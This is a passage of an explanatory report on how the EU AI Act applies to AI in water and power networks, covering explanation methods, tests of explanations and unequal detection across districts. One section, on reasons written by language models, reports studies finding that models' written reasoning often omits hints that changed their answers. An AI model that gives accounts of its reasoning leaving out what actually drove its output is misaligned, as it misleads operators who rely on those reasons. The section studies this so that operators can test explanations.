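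Under Article 10(3), the data must also suit the system's purpose, represent the conditions of use well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Where applicable, the data must have statistical properties appropriate to the people or groups in relation to whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider can meet these criteria with a combination of data sets, which helps a utility that has a lot of data from some zones and little from others.

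Under Article 10(4), the data must take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, to the extent that its purpose requires. Suppose a supplier trains a leak detector on data from a flat city with iron pipes, then sells it to a hill town with plastic pipes. Pressure behaves differently in the hill town, so even a large data set from the flat city does not make up for the lack of suitable data.

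Read literally, Article 10 covers bias in the data, but a model can also treat districts unequally because of a design decision. For example, a single alarm limit for all districts could miss small bursts in the largest ones, where they barely change the flow. Article 9 fills much of this gap by requiring the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever their cause. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. For a water utility, these might include people who depend on the water supply for home dialysis.

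### Reporting performance for specific groups

Deployers can respond to unequal performance only if they know about it. Under Article 13(3)(b)(v), the instructions for use must state, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific persons or groups "on which the system is intended to be used". Annex IV requires similar figures in the technical documentation.

This wording suits a system that assesses people, such as one that ranks job applicants. A burst alarm analyses water pipes, so it is less clear that anyone uses it "on" the residents of a district. A provider could plausibly argue that it has no such groups to report.

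The argument would not achieve much, because Article 13(3)(b)(ii) separately requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, and sparse sensors are one. Annex IV also requires the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", without limiting them to systems used on people. The provider of a network model should therefore report performance by type of zone, so that the utility can compare those zones with what it knows about the people who live there.

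### Feedback loops and sensor data

A model's mistakes can affect the data used to train its next version. Crews mostly dig where the model raises a burst alarm, so the utility confirms more bursts in zones where the model already works well. In other zones, small bursts go undiscovered and the utility records those days as normal. A model trained on these records will be even less likely to raise an alarm there.

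Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. This clearly covers a model that updates itself every night. It is doubtful whether it covers one that an engineer retrains once a year and tests before release. The difference has limited effect because Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine the new training data for bias in either case, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

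Under Article 26(4), the deployer must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. Input data are what the model receives in operation, which for the burst alarm are live pressure and flow readings. A utility normally owns its sensors, so it cannot blame the supplier if the model stops finding bursts in one part of the city because the utility left broken meters there unrepaired.

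### No fairness measure and no threshold

The Act does not define bias. It also does not specify which measure a provider should compare between groups, such as detection rates or false-alarm rates, or how large a difference is acceptable. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it sets no numerical values.

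Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and the provider must set these itself. Under Article 9(6), the tests must also ensure compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. The best reading is therefore that a provider must decide in advance how much unequal performance it will accept, as well as what overall accuracy it wants. If it chooses the limit after seeing the results, it can make almost any model pass.

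Because suppliers can choose their own fairness measures, two of them could apply different measures to the same leak detector and disagree about whether it is fair. An assessor cannot use the Act to settle the disagreement, but can ask whether the chosen measure reflects the harm in question. If the harm is undetected bursts, for example, a measure based only on false alarms would be a poor choice.

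### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority or people in poor health, a provider may need to know who belongs to these groups. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing such data, which it calls special categories of personal data, unless an exception applies. Article 4a of the AI Act provides a legal basis for processing this data to detect and correct bias.

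Article 4a(1) allows providers of high-risk systems to process these data exceptionally, to the extent strictly necessary for their duties under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Article 4a(2) extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems but does not require them to process the data. The European Parliament and Council justify the extension in recital 9 of the 2026 amendment by noting that deployers' actions can also result in harmful biases.

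The conditions are strict, and all of them must hold:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
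- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

A utility will seldom meet the first condition. Income is not a special category, and a utility can compare detection rates between richer and poorer districts using published census statistics for whole areas. The same statistics may be good enough for comparisons by ethnic origin or age. If they are, the utility does not need sensitive data about individual customers, so Article 4a does not allow it to collect them.

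The ban on sharing is a problem when the provider and the deployer are different companies, because the utility cannot rely on Article 4a to send the software firm any records it holds of customers with medical needs. The utility could run the comparison itself and send only aggregate results. Deletion also makes it harder to repeat the test after retraining, because the utility will have to show again that it needs the data.

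Article 4a already applies, so providers need not wait until December 2027 to look for bias lawfully. The European Parliament and Council wanted them to be able to do so while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

### What infrastructure operators are spared

Two of the Act's best-known protections for individuals do not apply to infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III.

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those groups, and what to do if those risks materialise. Article 27(1) exempts systems intended for use in critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2).

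To answer Eurelectric's question, an electricity company, public or private, does not have to carry out the assessment for a model that is high-risk as a safety component of the grid. The exception applies to that area of use, not to the company as a whole. The company must still do the assessment for any AI system covered by point 5(b) that it uses to assess individual customers' creditworthiness. For a high-risk recruitment tool, it must do the assessment if it is a body governed by public law or a private entity that provides public services. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare and housing as examples of such services and does not mention energy or water, but the list is not exhaustive, so a utility should not assume that its services fall outside this category.

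Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them. This article, too, excludes systems under point 2. If the burst alarm misses a burst and a resident's cellar floods, the resident therefore cannot use Article 86 to seek an explanation from the utility.

The legislators did not explain these exclusions in the recitals on the two subjects. They may have reasoned that models for pipes and cables rarely make decisions about individuals, which is true, but such models can still lead to worse service in some districts than in others. For infrastructure, nobody has to record in advance which residents the deployer's use of the system may harm, so finding unfairness depends largely on the provider's work under Articles 9 and 10.

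### What remains for affected people

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a provider or deployer has infringed the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, including about systems used in critical infrastructure. Complaining does not give the person a right to an explanation or compensation, but the authority can demand the technical documentation, which members of the public have no right to see.

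Article 26(11), which also applies to infrastructure, requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. This duty will rarely apply to the burst alarm, because its output is about a zone, but it could apply to a model that decides which households lose power first in an emergency. Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

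The Act does not replace other law. Recital 63 states that a system's high-risk classification does not mean its use is lawful under data protection or other rules. If a model uses personal data, such as household smart-meter readings, the GDPR applies in full. The utility may need a data protection impact assessment, even though Article 27 exempts it from the fundamental rights impact assessment. Where applicable, Article 26(9) requires the utility to use the provider's instructions when carrying out the data protection assessment.

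The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

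The judgment matters to an energy supplier whose software automatically refuses a contract or disconnects a household. Adding a token human check may not take the supplier outside its scope. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Neither judgment helps the neighbours of an undetected burst, because the burst alarm uses readings for a whole zone, which normally identify nobody, and makes no decision about a particular person.

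Discrimination law can apply without any personal data. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (C-83/14, 2015), an electricity company had mounted meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but below two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that the EU's Race Equality Directive covered this practice and that a non-Roma resident could also rely on the directive. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the practice was discriminatory. A model that consistently led to slower repairs in such a district could raise the same issue, even if it received no data on ethnic origin. The company would then have to show that the practice served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

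No EU directive prohibits a utility from giving customers worse service because they are poor, though some national laws may. In this respect, the provider's duty under Article 10 is wider than discrimination law, because it covers bias that is likely to affect health and safety. The residents cannot enforce that duty as a personal right to equal service, but they can report a suspected breach to the authority.

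### Duties and evidence

The last column of this table lists evidence an inspector could reasonably ask to see for a model like the burst alarm. The Act does not prescribe this evidence.

| Duty | Article | Who bears it | What would show it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outputs interpretable | 13(1) | Provider | A trial in which control-room staff correctly state what sample alarms mean |
| Supply clear and complete instructions for use | 13(2) and (3) | Provider | Instructions that give both error rates, the share of alarms that are real bursts, and the conditions that reduce accuracy |
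| Enable staff to interpret, disregard and stop the system | 14(4) | Provider | Working controls, and a trial in which staff use them |
| Assign competent staff with authority | 26(2) | Deployer | Named people, training records and written authority to disregard an alarm |
| Document the model's logic and the measures for interpreting it | 11 and Annex IV | Provider | A current file with reasons for the chosen explanation method, or for having none |
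| Examine data for harmful bias and mitigate what is found | 10(2)(f) and (g) | Provider | A record of the biases considered, the method of search, the findings and the corrections |
| Use representative data that suit the setting | 10(3) and (4) | Provider | A comparison of the training and test data with the zones where the model will run |
| Test against limits set in advance | 9(8) | Provider | Metrics and thresholds with an earlier date than the test results |
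| Report performance for specific groups, when appropriate | 13(3)(b)(v) | Provider | Error rates by type of district, or a written reason for leaving them out |
| Control feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | 15(4) | Provider | Checks in zones without alarms, with the results added to the training data |
| Keep input data relevant and representative | 26(4) | Deployer, as far as it controls the data | Records of sensor coverage and failures in each zone |
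| Meet the conditions for sensitive data, if used | 4a | Whoever processes the data | Reasons why other data would not do, access records and proof of deletion |
| Inform people about systems that help to make decisions about them | 26(11) | Deployer | A notice to the people concerned, or a note on why the system makes no such decisions |

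## Producing explanations that engineers can use, and testing them

Article 13 requires outputs that the control room can interpret, but it leaves the explanation method to the provider. A sensible provider starts with who needs the explanation and what that person has to decide. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* lists four audiences: data scientists, operators of the system, affected people, and outside examiners such as regulators and auditors. It recommends fitting each explanation to the time available, the user's expertise and the stakes. For the burst alarm, these people matter most:

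| Who | What they decide | What helps them |
|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | Whether to send a crew now | The readings that raised this alarm, and the readings that would have cleared it |
| Maintenance planner | Which sensors and pipes to replace first | Patterns over many alarms, such as one meter behind most of the false ones |
| Developer | Whether the model has learned something wrong | Detailed results on how the output responds to changed inputs |
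| Inspector | Whether the provider's account of the model is true | A documented method, with tests that the inspector can repeat |

The burst alarm goes off slightly more than once a day, so the shift operator can spend several minutes on each alarm. A grid operator facing a cascade of line failures needs a much shorter explanation.

### Ways to explain an alarm

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could misstate why it raised an alarm. This advantage shrinks as the model grows. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) that even decision trees and linear models can become too complex for some users to follow.

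The provider of a black-box model has to add an explanation. Attributions are a common choice because the software that computes them works with almost any model and reduces hundreds of readings to a short ranked list. However, the numbers are hard to interpret.

A counterfactual is a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. A shift operator can use it to see what reading would have cleared an alarm. But several changes may clear the same alarm, and some, such as a negative pressure, are physically impossible.

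The system can also show similar past cases and what the crew found in each. An engineer can then look up the repair record and use what they remember of the site. This works less well for rare events. The fictitious utility has recorded an average of only two bursts per zone, so the nearest match may come from a quite different part of the network.

A language model can turn any of these explanations into plain sentences and answer follow-up questions. But if it receives only the readings and the alarm, it has no information about how the detector reached its output and can only write a plausible account. It is safer to have it report figures that staff can check. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) takes this approach on a small test network. When its system recommends which loads to reconnect after an outage, the explanation lists the critical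 loads restored, any voltage violations and any overloaded lines, all from a conventional calculation. An operator can use these figures to verify that the plan is sound, but they do not show why the system proposed it.

### Shapley values and the two-sensor alarm

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The credit for input *i* is

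$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of them without *i*. The value *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual readings and all others have normal ones. The bracket is the change in output when input *i* also takes its actual reading. The fraction weights each group so that the result is the average of this change over every order in which the readings could switch from normal to actual. SHAP, the most widely used software for these values, usually averages over a sample of past data instead of using a single normal reading.

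Suppose two pressure sensors, A and B, are on the same main and both read low. The output is 1 (alarm) if either or both readings are low, and 0 (no alarm) if both are normal.

| Order of change | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B first, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The formula gives the same result for A: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. The two credits add up to 1, the difference between an alarm and no alarm.

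If A returns to normal, B still triggers the alarm and the output stays at 1, so treating each sensor as half the reason for the alarm wrongly suggests that correcting one would weaken it.

Now suppose the model raises an alarm only when both sensors read low. Each sensor again gets a credit of ½, but correcting either one now clears the alarm. **The same attribution fits two models that respond in opposite ways.**

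The operator should conclude only that both low readings contributed. To find out how the alarm depends on them, someone has to rerun the model with A corrected, with B corrected, and with both corrected. If either reading alone is enough to trigger the alarm, a fault in sensor A is no reason to dismiss it, because B's reading still supports it. The operator would need to find that both readings are wrong, or that they have a harmless common cause such as a planned valve closure. If both sensors are faulty, their readings are no longer evidence of a burst, but the operator still doesn't know whether the pipe is intact.

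The credits are hard to interpret here because the sensors interact. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows that Shapley values behave as people expect when a model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate effect for each input. In its medical example of a non-additive model, the credit for age rises with age across many patients, but raising one particular patient's age in the calculation, with nothing else changed, lowers the predicted risk of heart disease.

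### Counterfactuals for a water network

Artelt and colleagues developed a counterfactual method for water networks. Their detector uses linear regression to forecast each sensor's reading from the other sensors, then compares the forecast with the actual reading. When the detector raises an alarm, the explanation method searches stored sets of fault-free readings that would not have raised it and picks the one closest to the current readings. They call the sensor-by-sensor difference between the two sets a counterfactual fingerprint.

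The comparison readings are physically possible because they occurred in the data. The fingerprint also helps distinguish leaks from sensor faults. In one simulated example, a sensor at node 13 reads too high or too low, and the largest change in the fingerprint is at that sensor. In another, a leak opens at node 17. The largest change is at the nearest sensor, but other sensors' readings also have to change because a leak lowers the pressure around it.

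This helps a shift operator choose between sending a digging crew and sending a technician to replace a sensor. However, the method recognises only the types of event in its training data, so it could classify a fire hydrant in use as a leak. It also treats each moment separately, so a long event produces a long series of fingerprints.

### How attributions fail

The two-sensor problem is a small case of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers attribution methods with two properties: the credits add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, and in an additive model each credit depends only on its own input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

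They proved that, for such methods, an input's credit need not reveal how the model responds to that input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, any credit for a pressure sensor can occur with any response of the output to small changes in the sensor's reading. An engineer who sees only the credit therefore cannot tell whether a higher reading would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

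The theorem limits how well any test can perform if it uses only the credits. Suppose an engineer uses such a test to check whether the model responds to a sensor at all. The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising a model that does respond, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising one that does not. The sum of the two cannot exceed 1, which is the sum a coin toss achieves.

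A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. They then varied one input at a time and compared each network's actual response with the response inferred from the attribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based only on small changes around the current input did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but nothing indicated in advance when they would.

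The proposed remedy is to run the model many times with changed inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a relevant response over 90% of the time, with no false detections. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing all combinations of several hundred readings is infeasible, but an engineer can test the few sensors named in an explanation.

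Different explanation methods may also attribute the same prediction to different sensors. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four data sets, and found that the methods often disagreed. In its interviews, 84% of practitioners had encountered this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve it. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because methods that share assumptions can make the same mistake.

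Disagreement among explanations matters more when the party supplying them has an interest in the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* contrasts cooperative settings, such as debugging, with adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. In a dispute, the supplier can choose among many defensible explanations, and the recipient may be unable to tell. The paper adds that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would often learn more by testing the model's decisions directly.

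A utility and its software supplier normally cooperate, but that may change if the model misses a burst pipe and a street floods. The supplier then has a reason to prefer an explanation that blames the utility's sensors. The utility can reduce the risk of a biased explanation by agreeing with the supplier on the explanation method, its settings and the baseline before the model goes into service, and by keeping the ability to rerun the calculation without the supplier.

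### Reasons written by language models

A language model can generate reasons for its recommendation, but these may leave out what drove the output. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

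The best model acknowledged the hint in 89.9% of such cases and the worst in 39.7%. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are probably all that a control-room screen would show.

These percentages do not carry over directly to infrastructure. The models are no longer the newest, the tasks were exam questions, and three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Written reasoning may also be more reliable on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An operator who wants to rely on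 stated reasons should therefore test them on the utility's own cases.

### Tests an operator can run

Engineers can test an explanation by replacing each reading it names with the usual value for that hour, first one at a time and then all together. The usual value is a better replacement than zero, because a pressure sensor that loses power also reads zero and the model may react to that. If the alarm stays on after all the named readings have been replaced, the explanation has missed something. Replacing readings only one at a time can mislead when either of two sensors is enough to keep the alarm on, because neither change has any effect by itself. Engineers can then compare the results with those from replacing the same number of readings that the explanation does not name. If the alarm clears just as often, the explanation's ranking of readings is worthless.

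The same test works for written explanations. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which the tester changes the factors presented as decisive and checks whether the model behaves as the explanation implies.

Developers can also test the attribution method by applying it to a copy of the model with randomized parameters. If the attributions barely change, they reflect the input readings rather than what the model has learned.

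Engineers can test whether an explanation holds up under sensor noise by adding small random errors to the readings, no larger than the sensors' rated accuracy, and recalculating the explanation a hundred times. If the alarm persists but the top-ranked sensor keeps changing, they should not use the ranking to decide where to dig. The Explanation Cards paper defines credits as locally stable if each one stays within a set tolerance for all similar inputs. Because the credits and the baseline add up to the output, the credits can be stable only where the output is stable.

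One way to test explanations is to plant a known fault. Artelt and colleagues simulated leaks and four kinds of sensor fault: random noise, loss of power, an offset and a slow drift. They trained a decision tree to tell leaks from sensor faults, once with the fingerprints and once with the plain forecast errors. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of real events found and has a maximum of 1.

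| Network and event | With fingerprints | With forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Hanoi, sensor faults | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| L-Town, leaks | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| L-Town, small leaks | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Hanoi is a small standard network, and L-Town is larger and more realistic. For L-Town, the researchers tested the tree with different water demand and some valves closed, which makes the result more convincing. But when they replaced the tree with a method that compares each event with its nearest past cases, the fingerprints' advantage on L-Town almost disappeared. Noisy sensors were the hardest to recognise. In Hanoi, the tree identified only 59% of them as sensor faults, and each of the others could have led to a crew being sent to look for a leak that did not exist.

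A utility can repeat this on its own network. EPANET is the standard hydraulic simulator, and Vaquet and colleagues offer a toolbox, ATMN, that generates scenarios with chosen leaks and sensor faults. The utility can also open a hydrant at an agreed time, which draws water much as a burst does, and see which sensors appear in the explanation. If a distant sensor appears, the engineer should replace its reading with a normal value and run the model again. If the output changes, the model depends on that sensor, so the fault lies in the model. If the output stays the same, even when the engineer corrects other readings along with that one, the explanation is probably at fault.

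**A trial can compare engineers' decisions with and without the explanation.** Each engineer judges past alarms whose true causes the utility knows, some with the explanation and some without, in random order. About 15% of the alarms should be real bursts, as in normal operation, because people adjust to how often an alarm turns out to be true. The utility should record correct decisions, time taken and workload. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of cybersecurity alerts, also counted how often participants changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. A utility that does the same should count changes for the better and for the worse separately.

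Tests of an explanation need to measure more than whether engineers like it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants looked at the explanations and valued them, but their acceptance of advice and their confidence did not change significantly. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of collision avoidance at sea, participants liked explanations that compared the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants accept wrong advice more often.

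Comparable trials with grid or water operators are hard to find, though some control rooms already use AI advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that a transmission operator uses the GridOptions tool, which offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the decision to them. This shows that the tool is used, but not that explanations improve decisions. Artelt and colleagues call a trial with users an essential next step for their own method. Until such trials exist, a utility's own small trial may be the best evidence it can show an inspector.

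### Should the model be a black box at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these problems by using a model that is interpretable from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that high-stakes decisions require such models. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because the difference is often small when the inputs are meaningful quantities, and developers who understand their model can find and correct its mistakes. Pressure and flow readings are meaningful quantities, so her argument applies well to the burst alarm.

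Making a model explainable can reduce its accuracy on some tasks. Khaled, De Marinis and colleagues (2026) measured such a loss in *Explainable Fuzzy GNNs for Leak Detection in Water Distribution Networks*. They started with a graph neural network, which represents the water network as junctions connected by pipes. They then trained a second version on readings sorted into overlapping classes of low, medium and high. They could extract rules from this version, such as "if pressure is high at one junction and low at another, a leak at a third is 70% likely". The F1 score for detecting leaks fell from 0.938 to 0.889. When the model also had to locate the leak, the detection score fell from 0.858 to 0.814.

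Khaled and colleagues consider this loss insignificant compared with the gain in explainability. A utility might disagree, since each percentage point lost from the burst alarm's detection rate means two more missed bursts in 1,000 days. But the experiment is weak evidence against Rudin. The second version is not interpretable from the start, because it is still a neural network and a separate program extracts its rules afterwards. The researchers also seem to have tried many configurations of the ordinary network but only one of the version with rules, which could account for part of the difference. All the data came from simulations of the small Hanoi water network.

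Each provider therefore has to settle this question by experiment. It should build the best interpretable model it can, test it on the same data as the black box, and keep both results in the technical documentation. If a short decision tree missed 21 bursts, one more than the burst alarm, with no more false alarms, the utility would have little reason to accept a neural network and the work of explaining it. If the tree missed 60 bursts, Rudin's position would be hard to defend to residents whose streets had flooded.

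### Explanation Cards

A provider that uses a black box can at least document what its explanations mean. The Explanation Cards paper proposes attaching a short text to each explanation that states which conclusions the user may draw from it. The provider calculates these limits and puts them into plain language, so users do not have to work them out themselves.

One sample card is for a rejected loan applicant. The advice in the counterfactual is to save 100 Deutschmarks, the currency in the old data set behind the example. According to the card, saving any larger amount would also work, but the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account, and a change of job could alter the result.

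A second sample card, for doctors, accompanies Shapley values. The provider takes the 50 patients most similar to the current one, varies one input for each, and plots the range of changes in the prediction. The doctor can use the Shapley values as a guide to how the prediction responds to changes in the input if the range is narrow, but not if it is wide.

A card for the two-sensor alarm could be very short:

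> Both pressure sensors on this main read low. Either reading alone would raise the alarm, so the alarm is still valid if one sensor is faulty. It clears only if both readings return to normal. Ordinary sensor noise does not change this result.

This would help a shift operator more than two credits of ½. It takes more work to produce, because the provider must run the model with each combination of corrected readings and repeat the runs under noise. Text templates can automate much of the writing, but each explanation method and each use needs its own design. The existing samples cover tables of personal data, but a network whose readings change every few minutes may need a different format. The paper leaves user studies to future work, so a utility that adopts such cards should include them in its own trial with engineers.

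## Measuring and correcting unequal performance across a network

A model could miss bursts in one part of the city three times as often as in another even if every explanation of its alarms were accurate, because a missed burst raises no alarm to explain. To find such a gap, an engineer has to group the utility's records by area and compare the error rates.

### How a model without personal data can treat people unequally

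The burst alarm receives pressure and flow data but no information about who lives in a zone. It can still serve some residents worse, most obviously where the utility has installed fewer sensors. Vaquet and colleagues note that sensors are still scarce in water networks because they are expensive and take effort to install. A burst lowers the pressure most near the break. If the nearest sensor is far away, the drop it registers may be no larger than the pressure changes caused by ordinary variation in demand, and the model cannot tell the two apart.

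Fault records can also be less complete in some areas than in others. People who speak the local language poorly, or who no longer expect a response, may report burst pipes less often, so more days with small bursts in their streets are recorded as normal. Retraining on these records makes the model less likely to raise an alarm there, as also happens when the model's own alarms shape the records.

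Missing reports also inflate the detection rate, which counts only known bursts. Suppose a utility knows of 80 bursts in a district and its model found 66 of them, or 82.5%. If another ten bursts occurred that neither the model nor any resident reported, the true rate is 66 out of 90, or 73%.

Control systems can favour some users by design. The European Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a traffic controller that exchanges data with road users and "enables the prioritisation of certain road users over others". The Commission gives it this classification because a malfunction could cause collisions or block ambulances, but does not discuss who waits longer when the system works as intended. Few people would object to priority for ambulances or buses, but if the controller gives longer green phases to vehicles that send it data, pedestrians and drivers of older cars will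 wait longer so that others can save time. An operator can check for this by measuring the average wait for each kind of road user, including pedestrians.

### When a district can stand in for a protected group

Discrimination law protects people with particular characteristics, and living in a particular supply zone is not one of those characteristics. A district can stand in for a protected group if most of its residents belong to that group, as in the *CHEZ* case about electricity meters in a mostly Roma district, but the link is weaker in more mixed districts.

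*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (Iritie and Lenders, 2024) describes the standard of the EU's Court of Justice as comparing a disadvantaged group with a favoured one, for example by the share of people in each who receive a positive decision. EU law also requires that the people compared be in similar situations. The paper cites a proposed baseline measure for this, conditional demographic parity, which compares groups only after allowing for chosen factors.

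Much depends on which factors those are. Suppose an ethnic minority lives mainly in 40 of the fictitious utility's 100 zones. Thirty of these 40 zones have few sensors, but only ten of the other 60 do. If the model finds 82.5% of bursts in zones with few sensors and 95% elsewhere, and bursts are equally common everywhere, it finds about 86% in the minority's zones and 93% in the rest. This gap disappears when only zones with similar numbers of sensors are compared, because the detection rate in this example depends only on the sensors.

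A comparison of burst detection between districts can reasonably adjust for burst size and pipe material, which affect detection in any district. Sensor density is different because the utility decides where to put its sensors, and residents may be complaining about that decision. An assessor should therefore first ask for the comparison without an adjustment for sensor density.

Much unequal service is lawful, because the EU's equal-treatment directives do not cover discrimination by income and cover age discrimination only in employment. Some is also defensible, such as when a utility has fewer sensors in a hill district because each one there would protect only a handful of homes. A gap is harder to defend if it exists because nobody compared the districts. In both cases, the provider must look for harmful bias under Article 10.

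### Fairness measures for a water network

Strotherm and Hammer were, to their knowledge, the first to study fairness in this field, in *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks* (2024, first published in 2023). They divide the network into areas and treat the customers in each area as a "protected group". They use the term more broadly than the law does, since their groups are defined only by location. They expect a fair detector to find leaks equally well in every area.

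They adapt two established measures. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the detector raises an alarm, $Y=1$ that there is a leak somewhere in the network, and $S_k=1$ that there is a leak in area *k*. **Disparate impact** is the smallest ratio between the alarm rates of any two areas:

$$\mathrm{DI}=\min_{j,k}\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S_j=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S_k=1)}$$

A value of 1 means equal treatment. Strotherm and Hammer aim for at least 0.8, which is also the threshold in the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidance. EU law sets no such minimum.

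**Equal opportunity** compares only cases in which there really was something to find, and takes the largest difference between two areas:

$$\mathrm{EO}=\max_{j,k}\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S_j=1,Y=1)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid S_k=1,Y=1)\bigr|$$

For equal opportunity, 0 means equal treatment. In most applications the two measures can conflict, because disparate impact does not account for whether a positive output was correct. They cannot conflict in this study, because a leak in area *k* is also a leak in the network. The condition $Y=1$ therefore adds nothing, and both formulas compare the areas' detection rates. Disparate impact is the lowest rate divided by the highest, and equal opportunity is the highest minus the lowest.

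Neither formula, as used here, compares false alarms across areas. The detector raises a single alarm for the whole network, so a false alarm can't be attributed to any one area.

### The gap in the Hanoi network

Strotherm and Hammer tested a standard detector on a simulation of the Hanoi network, which has 32 nodes and 34 pipes. Three nodes had pressure sensors. They divided the nodes into three areas and simulated leaks 5, 10 and 15 centimetres in diameter at every node in turn.

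This detector, like that of Artelt and colleagues, forecasts each sensor's reading from the other sensors. It raises an alarm if the forecast error at any sensor exceeds a set threshold. This makes it an ensemble, a model that combines several simpler ones. The researchers first set the thresholds by hand to maximize accuracy.

Accuracy was 62% for the smallest leaks, 80% for the medium ones and 88% for the largest. With the largest leaks, the detector raised an alarm for every reading taken during a leak in the best-served area, but for only 64% of those in the worst-served one. Disparate impact was therefore 0.64 and equal opportunity 0.36. **A detector can look good overall and still miss over a third of the evidence of large leaks in one area.**

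### Fairer thresholds and what they cost

The remedy changes only the detector's thresholds. Lowering the threshold at a sensor that responds to leaks in a badly served area will catch more of those leaks, and raising a threshold elsewhere can offset some of the extra false alarms. Strotherm and Hammer used two computer search methods to look for the best combination of thresholds.

In the first approach, the computer maximises performance but must keep the link between alarms and each area weak. The measure of that link is the covariance

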